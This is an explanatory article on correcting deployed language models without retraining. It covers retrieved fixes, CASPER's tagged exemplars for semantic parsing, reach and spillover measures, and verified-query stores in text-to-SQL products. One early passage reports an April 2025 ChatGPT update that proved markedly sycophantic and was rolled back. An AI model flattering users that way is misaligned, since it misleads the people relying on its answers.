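# Correcting a deployed language model without retraining: retrieved fixes, guiding exemplars and how far they reach

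## What a hotfix is and how its success is measured

A hotfix for a language model corrects specific outputs of a deployed model without retraining it. The term comes from software engineering, where it means a quick, unplanned repair that removes the symptoms of a serious fault, with less attention than usual to whether the repair is correct under all conditions. Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, applied the term to language models and said a hotfix should be temporary, small, quick to obtain and aimed at one issue. In the method described here, an operator writes the correction into an editable collection called the store. When a similar query arrives, the system retrieves the correction and adds it to the model's input alongside the query.

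A language model computes its replies from its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Once a company deploys the model (puts it into service), the weights normally stay the same, and the model uses them to answer every user's queries. The model's own knowledge is what it answers from its weights alone, with no fix in its input. Some of this knowledge is wrong from the start and some goes out of date, and the model will repeat the errors to everyone who asks until somebody corrects them.

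### Why operators hesitate to retrain

Retraining a model from scratch is too much work to fix a single error. Yang and Lo cite a code model with 2.7 billion parameters (weights) that took six weeks to train on eight graphics processors, and they point out that whoever wants to repair a model may not have its original training data. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, takes far less time. One pass over their data took 71 minutes for a model with 350 million parameters.

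For a large service, the steps around training probably cause much of the delay. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how each ChatGPT update goes through new post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text), then automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. An update in April 2025 went through all these steps and was still markedly sycophantic. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began returning to the older model, which took about 24 hours. The edit needed no retraining, but it applied to every conversation, whereas a hotfix as defined here should affect only the queries that need it.

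Retraining can also disrupt answers that were fine. In *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation*, Pasupat, Zhang and Guu (2021) distinguish two forms of this disruption. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge, and model churn is instability in the predictions on individual examples after fine-tuning. They worked with a semantic parser, which turns a request such as "wake me at six" into a structured command. When they fine-tuned a parser only on a small set of alarm requests, its accuracy on other kinds of request eventually fell. Mixing the old training data back in fixed the problem but required more computation.

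*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting, fine-tuning a model only on new facts made its recall of old facts collapse, then recover as training on the same new facts continued, and then slowly decline. Much of the early loss was therefore a loss of access to facts that were still in the weights. An operator who inserts one fact with a short training run may not see this recovery, because the run may stop while recall is still low.

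It is less clear how bad forgetting is in practice than the older literature suggests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training, across almost 30 combinations of model and training, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. After instruction tuning, forgetting was worst on questions of culture and general knowledge. They counted forgetting item by item because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

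The same way of counting applies when a new model version replaces an old one. A negative flip is a query that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is

P(new version wrong | old version right).

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, report that when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", which the benchmark counts as correct, and its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". Qwen3 still scored about four points higher on average across their tasks. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, had already documented negative flips in text classification, where an update turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found negative flip rates above 60% in the worst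 combinations of update and task, with more flips where the new model was only slightly better than the old.

Current models show the effect at a milder level. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used successive models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded better overall than version 3.1, yet it got 5.7% of the instances wrong that the older version had graded correctly. All of these figures describe changes of a whole version, so they don't measure how often fine-tuning a model on one fact causes such errors. They do show that a better average doesn't guarantee that previously correct answers stay correct.

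*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes at least three faults that the team first tried to fix by retraining before finding that a change applied while the system runs worked better. The team's policy is now to try such changes first. Speech recognisers are a different kind of system from language models, but the trade-off between retraining and changing a running system is much the same.

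### The exact-match filter

The simplest hotfix is an exact-match filter placed in front of the model. The filter holds a list of queries, each with a prepared output. If an incoming query is identical to a listed one, the system returns the prepared output; otherwise the query goes to the model. Pasupat and colleagues report that "hotfix" filters are a common way to handle problem queries in industrial parsers, and their parser extends the idea to queries that only resemble a listed one.

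An invented company, Acme, illustrates the limits. Hale was its chief executive for many years, and the model learned this in training. Ruiz has now replaced Hale, so the operator stores the fix "Acme's chief executive is now Ruiz" under the question "Who is Acme's chief executive?".

| Query | Relation to the fix | Right answer now | Answer with an exact-match filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Acme's chief executive? | stored question | Ruiz | Ruiz |
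| Who runs Acme? | paraphrase | Ruiz | Hale (wrong) |
| Where did Acme's chief executive study? | consequence | Ruiz's university | Hale's university (wrong) |
| Who ran Acme in 2015? | near miss | Hale | Hale |

The filter corrects the stored question and nothing else. The near miss comes out right only because the filter leaves it alone.

Something similar happened in January 2026, when Google removed its AI Overviews (machine-written summaries above the search results) for certain questions about the normal range of liver tests. The Independent reported that slightly altered searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced the summaries. Some hours later, none of the altered searches did, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. An exact-match filter would produce this gap, but Google has not disclosed how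 it removed the summaries and may have used another method.

### Finding similar queries and learning from examples

To catch "Who runs Acme?", a system needs a measure of similarity that looks past the wording. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, which a separate model computes in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

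cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths when each is treated as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which contain many more numbers. Pasupat and colleagues embedded every query in a store of about 16,000 entries, ranked them all by cosine similarity to the incoming query and took the top five.

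A query's similarity in meaning to the stored question is an imperfect guide to whether the fix should affect it. The fix should change the answer to "Where did Acme's chief executive study?" but not to "Who ran Acme in 2015?", yet the second question may well be closer to the stored one. If so, no single cut-off on the cosine will include the first and exclude the second. Some systems therefore add a scope classifier, a model trained to predict whether a stored fix applies to a query.

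Once the system has found the fix, it has to get the model to use it. It relies on the ability of large language models to pick up a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. This ability became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. An exemplar is one such example, consisting of an input and its desired output. For Acme, the exemplar is the stored question together with the answer "Ruiz", and the system adds the pair to the model's input along with the new query. The store can also hold the bare fact as a sentence. Changing an answer by placing a corrected fact in the input is called in-context editing.

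### Scope, reach and spillover

The scope of a fix is the set of queries whose answers it should change. For Acme, that includes the stored question, its paraphrases and its consequences, but excludes the near miss and queries unrelated to Acme. Deciding what is in scope takes judgement. "Tell me about Acme's leadership" is probably in scope, and for "Write a short history of Acme", the fix should change only the last paragraph of the answer.

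Reach is the share of in-scope queries, other than the stored one, on which the corrected output appears. Spillover is the share of out-of-scope queries whose output the fix changes. Suppose a tester writes 20 in-scope and 20 out-of-scope queries about Acme. If the fix produces the right new answer on 15 of the in-scope queries and changes the answer on 2 of the out-of-scope ones, its reach is 75% and its spillover is 10%. An exact-match filter scores zero on both. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a system that answered "Ruiz" to everything would have full reach on paraphrases but very high spillover.

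Both numbers also depend on which queries the tester picks. Almost any fix will have a spillover near zero on twenty questions about the weather, and a set of near misses is a much harder test. Reach is similarly easy to inflate when every in-scope query is a paraphrase. A query about a consequence is harder because the fix doesn't include where Ruiz studied, so the system has to get that second fact from the model's own knowledge or from another document.

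Retrieved fixes have one structural advantage over retraining. If the system retrieves nothing for a query, the model processes the same input with the same weights as before, so the fix cannot have altered the reply. The damage is confined to queries for which the system wrongly retrieves a fix. Testers still have to allow for chance, since commercial models' replies can vary between runs even at the most deterministic setting. When Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini Flash runs three times, the share of exact matches with human grades had a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that averages are stable, though individual answers can change without moving the average.

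### Retrieved, then followed

A retrieved fix can fail in two places. The system may not find it, or the model may have it in view and answer "Hale" anyway. For an in-scope query,

P(success) = P(fix retrieved) × P(model follows it | fix retrieved).

If the system retrieves the Acme fix for 80% of in-scope queries, and the model follows it in 90% of those cases, the reach is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The operator can use the two rates to decide which step to improve. If the model followed every retrieved fix, the reach would rise only to 0.80, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 0.90, provided the model still followed the fix 90% of the time on the newly covered queries. It may follow the fix less often on those queries, because the ones that retrieval misses tend to be oddly worded.

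The formula also assumes that the model never gives the right answer without the fix. If it did so on a tenth of the queries for which retrieval failed, the total would be 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the extra 0.02 would not come from the fix. A tester can avoid this by keeping only queries that the model gets wrong without the fix.

Field data in this form are scarce. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 110 real queries to company support assistants. Their best method retrieved the stored correction 77.3% of the time and cited it 68.1% of the time. If citing a correction counts as following it, the second factor is about 0.88, but the researchers warn that a citation does not guarantee a corrected answer.

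Spillover is also the product of a retrieval rate and a follow rate. If the system retrieves the Acme fix for half of all near misses, and the model wrongly applies it to a fifth of those, spillover on near misses is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Loosening the similarity cut-off raises the retrieval rate for both paraphrases and near misses. Pushing the model to follow any fix it is given is likely to raise both follow rates. Most design choices in this field aim to improve one of these four probabilities without worsening another.

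### Fixes that change the model

Weight editing changes selected parameters so that the model itself produces the new answer. This requires no retrieval, but the model uses the changed weights for every query. Small trained add-ons leave the original weights unchanged and add extra parameters, which need their own training run. A retrieved fix is text that an operator can read and delete.

Some authors, including Yang and Lo, also call the add-ons hotfixes. Yang and Lo divide hotfixes into "online" ones, which change the prompt while the service runs, and "offline" ones, which change parameters and require a restart. They tested both on CodeGen, a family of code-writing models that often reproduced known bugs from their training data. The online fix added a comment describing the corrected code before the line to complete. For the offline fix, they mostly used LoRA, which freezes the model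 and trains small additional matrices inside it. They sampled ten completions for each test prompt and counted how many matched the known bug and how many matched its repair.

On the model with 2 billion parameters, the comment cut buggy completions by about 11% and raised repaired ones by 6%, while LoRA cut buggy completions by 48% and roughly doubled repaired ones. The LoRA add-on took up 13.9 megabytes, against 5.69 gigabytes for the model. Training clearly worked better, but the comparison is weak evidence about retrieved exemplars in current systems. The comment gave a description in words with no worked example, and the models were small and had no special training in following instructions.

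The add-on also hurt performance on unrelated work. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the share that the larger model could solve within a hundred attempts fell from 32.9% to 30.4%. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions raised it only to 31.1%.

Newer add-ons follow the same pattern. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors that a vendor can ship to customers as a safety patch. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) attaches a correction module, about 0.73% of the size of the frozen text model, that adjusts the model's output probabilities. The module was trained on 83,400 pairs of prompts and correct answers, far more data than one sentence about Acme.

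## Tagged exemplars that override a semantic parser

Fine-tuning on thousands of queries does little to teach a model to follow an extra exemplar in its input, and when the exemplar conflicts with that training, ignoring it is usually safer. Pasupat and colleagues tried to change this with CASPER (ControllAble Semantic Parser via Exemplar Retrieval), a parser they trained to copy from retrieved exemplars, and to copy more closely when a guiding tag accompanies them. The model is tiny by present standards, but the work is still worth studying because its main experiment isolates whether a model follows a suitable fix once the fix is in its input.

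The team worked with the English part of MTOP, a public dataset of requests to a digital assistant in 11 domains such as alarms, calling and music. It has 15,667 training queries, 2,235 development queries for use while building a system, and 4,386 test queries. Each query comes with the right command, which consists of an intent (what the user wants) and slots (the details). In a more compact notation than the original, "create alarm for 6h35" becomes:

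```
CREATE_ALARM(time = "for 6h35")
```

Exact match, the main score, is the share of outputs in which the whole command is correct. Template accuracy is the share in which the intents, the slots and their nesting are correct, regardless of the words that fill the slots. The scores below are percentages on development queries unless otherwise noted.

### One query through the parser

For the query "What's the biggest story today?", CASPER retrieves the five nearest stored queries, each with its command. It finds them using embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a ready-made model that the team left unchanged. The five include "what's the top story for today?" and "Tell me the biggest news story of the day."

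The system then joins everything into one string, with one separator before each exemplar and another between its query and its command:

```
What's the biggest story today?
  @@ what's the top story for today? ## GET_NEWS(reference = "top", type = "story", time = "for today")
  @@ Tell me the biggest news story of the day. ## GET_NEWS(type = "news story")
  @@ (three more exemplars)
```

T5-base, a text-to-text model with 220 million parameters that the team fine-tuned for the task, reads this string and writes the command. When the team fine-tuned T5 without exemplars, it produced a command with only the type and the time, and lost the word "biggest". With the exemplars, a version of CASPER got it right:

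```
GET_NEWS(reference = "biggest", type = "story", time = "today")
```

The model took the reference slot from the "top story" exemplar and filled it with a word from the new query. The other exemplar shown here has no such slot, so the model had to choose which exemplar to follow.

The same tendency sometimes causes errors. For "Do you have any reminders for me?", the closest exemplars were versions of "do I have any reminders for today?", whose commands name "I" as the person to remind. T5 without exemplars correctly chose "me", while CASPER chose "you". The exemplars had similar wording but put the person in a different grammatical position, which CASPER seems to have copied.

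Across the whole test set, exemplars helped a little. T5 scored 85.06, the main CASPER model 85.54, and the version in these examples 86.36. Retrieval was the bigger obstacle, since only 80.8% of development queries had at least one exemplar with the right template among the five retrieved. With an artificial retriever that used the right answer to return only exemplars with the same template, that version's exact match rose from 84.67 to 92.39.

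### Training the model to copy

CASPER always uses the five nearest exemplars once it is in service. During training, the researchers drew the five at random instead, with a preference for close ones. At each draw, the chance of picking the entry at rank j was proportional to

p(1 − p)^(j − 1), with p = 0.5.

On the first draw, the nearest entry had about a one-in-two chance of being chosen, the second-nearest about one in four, and the third about one in eight. Each chosen entry was removed from the pool before the next draw. The researchers also excluded any entry whose query was identical to the training query, because the input would then have contained the answer. Random draws expose the model to some poor exemplars, so it can learn when to disregard them. The benefit was small, with a score of 84.67 against 84.21 for a model that always trained on the nearest five.

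A model trained this way can still get by without copying labels. It sees the label for "get news" so often that it can memorise when to use it, and then a label that first appears in the store after training is of little use to it. The team's remedy was anonymised training. They replaced every intent and slot label in a training example, in the exemplars and the target alike, with a random number. With made-up numbers, the exemplar and target from the news query might become:

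```
exemplar: 42(7 = "top", 19 = "story", 3 = "for today")
target:   42(7 = "biggest", 19 = "story", 3 = "today")
```

The numbers change from one example to the next, so memorising that 42 means news doesn't help. The model has to find the number in the exemplars and copy it. The main CASPER model trained on equal parts of original and anonymised data.

The guiding tag lets the operator tell the model to copy exemplars more closely for particular queries. It is a fixed token (the team used "PLATINUM") that the system inserts before each exemplar. The model had to be taught what the tag meant, so the researchers built training data in which the tag was present and every exemplar shared the template of the right answer. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones, which had no tag and exemplars of varying quality. Since only the tagged exemplars always had the right structure, the model could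 lower its error by learning to follow them more closely.

All of this happens once, before deployment. Fine-tuning the T5 model took about two and a half hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Afterwards the operator changes the parser's behaviour by editing the store or switching the tag on.

### What the tag gained and what it cost

To test the tag, the researchers built an evaluation set that paired each query with exemplars sharing the correct answer's template. They also ran the ordinary development queries with whatever exemplars the retriever found.

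| Model | Tag present at test | Ordinary queries, exact match | Matched exemplars, exact match | Matched exemplars, template accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without exemplars | no | 83.18 | not reported | not reported |
| CASPER without tag training | no | 84.29 | 88.18 | 91.96 |
| CASPER with tag training | no | 83.91 | 89.26 | 93.19 |
| CASPER with tag training | yes | 80.58 | 93.02 | 97.74 |

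With matched exemplars, switching the tag on raised exact match by 3.76 points in the same model. The tagged model beat plain CASPER by 4.84 points, but part of that gain comes from its extra training data. A control model trained on the same extra examples without the tag reached an exact match of 90.74, so the data alone could account for 2.56 of the 4.84 points.

On ordinary queries, the tag lowered exact match by 3.33 points, or about 74 of the 2,235 queries, and left CASPER worse than T5 without exemplars. Closer copying explains both results. It helps on the matched set because every exemplar there has the right structure. Ordinary retrieval also returns exemplars with the wrong structure, and for about a fifth of queries none of the five has the right one.

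Even with the tag, the model must sometimes have used a template that none of its five exemplars had. If it had always used one of theirs, its template accuracy on ordinary queries could not have exceeded 80.8%, and its exact match would have been lower, because some commands with the right template contain the wrong words. In the matched set, about 95% of the commands with the right template were fully correct (93.02 / 97.74). At that rate, exact match here would have been at most 77%, but it was 80.58%.

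The 93.02% accuracy with the tag on includes queries the model already got right with it off (89.26% of the total), so it isn't the rate at which the model follows a fix. An operator wants to fix the other 10.74%, and the tag corrected at least 35% of those (3.76 / 10.74). It did better on template errors, the kind it was meant to fix, which fell by two-thirds, from 6.81% to 2.26%. These shares measure what the tag adds when suitable exemplars are already in the input, so they understate the combined effect of the exemplars and the tag.

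### Exemplars that do not fit

The researchers also gave the tagged model exemplars that had nothing to do with the query. In one case, the query was "call Nicholas and Natasha" and a tagged exemplar asked how to make chicken spaghetti. The exemplar's command looked up recipes, with chicken as an ingredient and spaghetti as the dish. The right output was a call to two contacts. The model produced this instead:

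```
GET_RECIPES(included_ingredient = "Nicholas", included_ingredient = "Natasha")
```

The parser copied the exemplar's intent and put the two names in an ingredient slot. It did not copy the exemplar's dish slot, so even here the match was incomplete. In a deployed assistant, this output would have triggered a recipe search.

In the other case, the query asked for the address where James works, and the exemplar was "create alarm for 6h35". The model wrongly adopted the alarm intent. It left out the time slot instead of inventing a time, but it put a request for James's location inside the alarm command, which makes no sense. Pasupat and colleagues interpret this as a balance between following the exemplars and producing a sane command. That balance improved only one detail of the output, and the user would still not have got the address.

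These two chosen examples show that a tagged exemplar can replace the whole action when it doesn't fit the query, but not how often this happens. An untagged exemplar that doesn't fit mostly affects a word or a slot, as with the reminder for "you".

### New domains and changed labels

A correction sometimes requires a command that the parser has never produced. To test this case, the researchers removed one domain from the training data, trained the parser on the rest, and then put 100 examples from the missing domain into the store. They repeated the experiment for five domains and averaged the results.

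| Model | New domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without exemplars | 5.65 | 82.73 |
| CASPER, original labels only | 39.15 | 84.07 |
| CASPER, original and anonymised labels | 43.90 | 83.87 |
| CASPER, anonymised labels only | 53.79 | 79.22 |

T5 had no access to the new examples and scored near zero except on calls, where it scored 24.92. It had seen the call label before, because many reminders in its training data contain a nested call, as in "Delete reminder to call husband". CASPER handled 44% of the new queries with no further training and lost no accuracy on the other domains. Training on anonymised labels alone gave the best result on the new domain, as expected of a model that can only copy, but lowered the score on the old domains by more than four points.

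The main CASPER model's scores varied widely by domain, from 68.29 on events and 63.98 on alarms to 30.68 on messages and 8.21 on music. The anonymised-only version scored 33.82 on music, so copying accounts for part of the gap, though both scores are low. With full training data for the new domain, CASPER would have averaged 88.61, about twice what it achieved with the 100 stored examples. Each domain had only one training run, so small differences between versions may be noise.

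In the alarm domain, Pasupat and colleagues compared the store with a brief round of fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. T5 overtook CASPER on the new queries after processing 512 examples, which is four training steps at their batch size of 128. They point out that fine-tuning had by then used much more computation than CASPER, which needed no fine-tuning. Still, four steps on a small model is not much, and a team that can release new weights within the hour might reasonably prefer to fine-tune. The stronger argument for the store is that fine-tuning also requires mixing in old data to prevent forgetting and testing before release, and it changes the model for every customer who shares it. With a store, each customer can have its own exemplars while the central model stays as it is.

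Another test changed the correct answers for queries that the parser already handled. The researchers merged ten pairs of labels before training and split them afterwards. For example, a model trained with a single label for looking up both events and reminders might now need a separate label for each. About 35% of development queries involved an affected label, and roughly half of those needed a different command after the split. The researchers then replaced the store's contents with relabelled training data.

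| Model | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without exemplars | 83.27 | 69.59 |
| CASPER | 84.52 | 81.21 |
| CASPER with tag training | 83.89 | 81.56 |

T5 lost almost exactly as much accuracy as expected of a model that gets every changed answer wrong, while CASPER kept most of its accuracy. CASPER scored a further 0.35 points higher when the system added the tag to any retrieved exemplar containing an affected label, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across three runs for each model. The tag may have helped, but anonymised training mattered more. Without anonymised training, CASPER scored 78.52 after the split, or 79.72 with the tag.

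This is good evidence that a store can override some of what a model has learned, although tests that completely reverse the meaning of labels create a sharper conflict. It is weaker evidence about single fixes, because the store held thousands of relabelled examples and a query about reminders probably retrieved several that agreed. An operator who has just found a fault may have only one exemplar, and the other four retrieved with it will come from the old data.

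### A trigger without a test

For hotfixes, Pasupat and colleagues propose adding the tag automatically. The system would use the retriever's similarity score to check whether a query resembles a known problem query and, if so, tag that query's exemplars. This check would be a simple version of the scope classifiers used in later systems.

The researchers did not test this. Their tag experiment used the right answer to select exemplars, and a deployed system doesn't have that answer. The appendices don't report a trial of a similarity trigger either. The label test did have an automatic trigger, but it looked for particular labels in the retrieved commands, which is a different and easier decision than judging similarity. The researchers therefore did not measure the tag's reach in deployment or its spillover onto near misses.

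The published figures allow a rough estimate of when tagging would help. The tag gains 3.76 points on queries like those in the matched set and loses 3.33 on ordinary ones, so a trigger that tagged a mixture of the two would break even if about 47% were like the matched set. A real trigger would tag a different mixture. Known problem queries offer more room for improvement than the matched set did, and near misses might do worse than ordinary queries because their exemplars look so plausible. To measure the actual effect, a tester would store a few dozen corrections, write paraphrases and near misses for each, and count the changed answers at several cut-offs.

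### Approved queries in text-to-SQL products

Commercial systems now use a similar design to answer questions about company data. They turn a question such as "What was the profit from California last month?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. This task, called text-to-SQL, is semantic parsing with a more powerful command language. Current models follow exemplars without CASPER's special training, so customers only have to add exemplars to the store.

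Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* gives the clearest description of an entry. Each entry pairs a question with the SQL that answers it, and can record who verified the pair and when. In the example entry for the California question, the SQL adds up profit for rows where the state is "CA" and calculates last month's start and end dates from the current date, so it stays correct as the months pass. When a user asks a similar question, Cortex Analyst (Snowflake's question-answering service) uses the stored query to write the new one, and its response identifies the entry it used. Snowflake warns that invalid or inaccurate entries can make the service less accurate.

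According to Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality*, Genie, the company's data assistant, can run an entry's stored SQL directly if the user's question matches the stored one. If the question is only similar, Genie uses the stored SQL as a guide and writes its own. An entry can also contain parameters, blanks that Genie fills from the question, so one stored query might work for every state. In chat mode, Genie labels an answer as verified when it has used the exact text of a parameterised query. Answers adapted from an example don't get this label, which is sensible because the approval covered only the original query.

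Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* separates the same two ideas less clearly. It describes verified queries in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, in one place as fixed SQL that runs when it matches a user's prompt, and in another as material from which the assistant learns a company's business logic. Google recommends providing them before glossaries and general instructions.

When the system runs the stored SQL unchanged, no model has to follow an exemplar, but a wrong match becomes more serious. If the system matched "What was the revenue from California last month?" to the profit question, it would correctly calculate profit when the user had asked for revenue, possibly with a label that encourages the user to trust the result. None of the three guides gives a similarity cut-off for a match or reports how often matches are wrong.

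Databricks gives authors some control over an example's scope by letting them attach guidance on when it is relevant. It also advises them to title each example with the most typical phrasing of the question. For anything that concerns only some prompts, Databricks recommends an example or a function over a general text instruction, because general instructions apply to every prompt. Each assistant can hold at most 100 instructions, and every example query counts as one. That is enough for a department's recurring questions, but CASPER's store is far larger.

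Some new entries come from past questions and queries. According to Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views*, the service groups frequent questions that match no stored entry and proposes up to ten verified queries, which a person must accept, edit or dismiss. Databricks searches for popular existing queries on the same tables and offers them for review, according to its *Create and manage a Genie Agent*. Both methods find common questions, which are not necessarily the ones the system answers wrongly. An operator who wants to fix a particular error still has to notice it and write the entry.

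Snowflake can also reuse part of a verified query for other questions. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example of a verified query for the number of active users last month. The service can extract the definition of "active" from the query's SQL and suggest it as a filter for other questions about active users. One approved query should then influence more answers, but more of them will be wrong if the definition was right only for the original question.

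### Measured gains from stored queries

The vendors' guides explain how the stores work but do not evaluate them. Chen, Bundele and colleagues at LinkedIn (2025) report results for a similar internal system in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*. The system is a chatbot with more than 300 weekly users, and its store holds example queries from the company's wikis and code. It filters the queries from code by age, how often people have run them and whether a user has certified them. It retrieves examples by similarity to the question and discards any that use no table relevant to the user's part of the company. Experts judged 53% of its answers on an internal benchmark correct or close to correct. The system also uses table descriptions, company jargon and a step that repairs faulty SQL, so this result doesn't show how much the store contributes.

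Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *MEM-SQL*. They built a benchmark of 1,600 requests, each derived from one or more of 823 verified queries. Some requests only reword the original question. Others change a value such as a year, keep part of the calculation inside a new query, or reuse only the way the original joins its tables. The researchers tested six models without the stored queries, with DAIL-SQL (an earlier method that retrieves question-and-query pairs as exemplars), and with their own system, MEM-SQL. The scores are the percentage of generated queries that returned the right result.

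| Model | No stored queries | Retrieved pairs (DAIL-SQL) | MEM-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40.2 | 48.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.1 | 42.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37.2 | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 35.2 | 39.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 28.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 |

Plain retrieval of pairs raised the average from 37.1% to 44.3%, and MEM-SQL raised it to 50.0%. All six models gained from both methods, so stored queries are still useful to models released this year. The best combination still failed on more than 40% of requests, although the store held relevant material for every request.

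MEM-SQL stores each verified query at several levels of detail. A question about Lewis Hamilton's average lap time at the 2009 Malaysian Grand Prix yields a template with blanks for the calculation, the year and the race. It also yields a reusable block that joins the tables for races, lap times and drivers, and a note on which column holds lap times. For a new question, the system lists what it needs from each level and looks for a match for every item. It uses a level only if

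min over needs a of [ max over stored items m of cos(a, m) ] > τ,

where τ is that level's threshold. The inner maximum finds the best stored match for each need and the outer minimum picks out the need with the worst one. If a question needs two blocks whose best matches score 0.95 and 0.40, an average of 0.675 would pass a threshold of 0.6, but the minimum of 0.40 fails. The system consults the full description of the database only if no level passes or the model judges the retrieved material insufficient. Mostly for this reason, MEM-SQL used about 77% fewer input tokens than the models did without stored queries.

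Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 29.7% on requests that draw on several stored queries, most sharply when the parts had to fit into a new query structure or share a join. For hotfixes, this suggests that a stored correction works best when a new question needs all of it, perhaps with a changed value, and that two corrections relevant to the same question may not combine well.

The benchmark can't measure spillover, because Wang and colleagues derived every request from the store and included none that the stored queries shouldn't affect. The requests are also partly synthetic. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the candidate requests and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them, so real users' questions may be vaguer.

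*MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does report damage to correct answers. Its system stores past corrections, each pairing a wrong query with its confirmed replacement, and uses them to repair new queries written by another system. This can go wrong because one correction often contains several repairs. In the paper's example, a past correction restricted a query to customers with orders, removed duplicate customers, and restricted it to active customers. A new query has only the duplicates problem. If the system applies the whole correction, it removes the duplicates but also drops customers who should be in the result. CASPER's recipe for Nicholas and Natasha has a similar cause, since the model took more from the exemplar than the query called for.

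MIRA (Memory-Item Reuse and Adaptation) therefore splits each correction into separate repairs before storing them. To find where one repair ends, it undoes one group of changes at a time, leaves the others in place, and checks against the database whether the result still does what the original question required. When a new query arrives, MIRA retrieves related repairs and applies one only if the question, the form of the new SQL and a check of the data all indicate the same error. If the rewritten query fails a final validation, the system keeps the original.

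On 1,785 queries from three text-to-SQL systems and 14 databases, MIRA repaired 261 wrong queries and broke 18 correct ones, a net gain of about 13.6 percentage points. The gain was 16.53 points on BIRD, a general benchmark, and 8.78 on ScienceBenchmark. About 14 repairs for each new error is encouraging, but that ratio depends on a safeguard that few other kinds of hotfix can have. A text-to-SQL system can query the database to check, for example, whether inactive customers exist. A fix for a question such as who runs Acme is harder to check because it is often the only up-to-date source.

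## What is stored: examples, facts, user feedback and rules

CASPER and the text-to-SQL products store queries with their correct outputs. An operator can also write a correction as a fact, a clarification, a rule or an explanation of the error. The table shows how the Acme fix might look in each form.

| Form | Entry in the store | What the model sees | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | "Who is Acme's chief executive?" → "Ruiz" | the pair, next to the new query | the answer and its format |
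| Fact | "Acme's chief executive is now Ruiz." | the sentence, next to the new query | the fact, to any question that depends on it |
| Clarification | "Who heads Acme?" → "By 'heads' I mean the chief executive, not the chair." | the clarification, attached to the new query | the meaning of a phrase |
| Rule | "If the question asks who runs Acme now, then the answer is Ruiz." | the rule, or only its consequence | the consequence, wherever the condition holds |
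| Explanation | "You named the executive you remembered, but the question asks who holds the post now." | a summary of several explanations, before every query | a way of reasoning |

The exemplar and the fact both contain the name Ruiz. The exemplar also shows the output's format, which matters more when the output is a parser's command than when it is a name. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a system that stores facts users supply to correct a model's errors and adds them to the input for new questions. The clarification fits a different fault, in which the model can correctly name who holds each post but misinterprets the question.

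### Clarifications of misunderstood requests

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of requests it had misunderstood. In the paper's main example, a user asks what word is similar to "good" and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system stores this clarification with the question. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and adds its clarification to the new question, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

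Users can give feedback without knowing the right answer, because GPT-3 outputs its interpretation of the task along with its answer. It learns to do this from worked examples in the prompt. Some of those examples also include a clarification and a reply that follows it, which shows the model how to use one. The system leaves a stored clarification out of the prompt if its similarity to the new question falls below a threshold.

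The researchers tested this with simulated users. GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of questions about synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences without the memory, and 98% with it. A simpler version, which filled every prompt with as many recent clarifications as would fit, reached 80% and cost about three times as much. On word puzzles such as anagrams, the simpler version reached 91% and the full version 90%, compared with 77% without memory.

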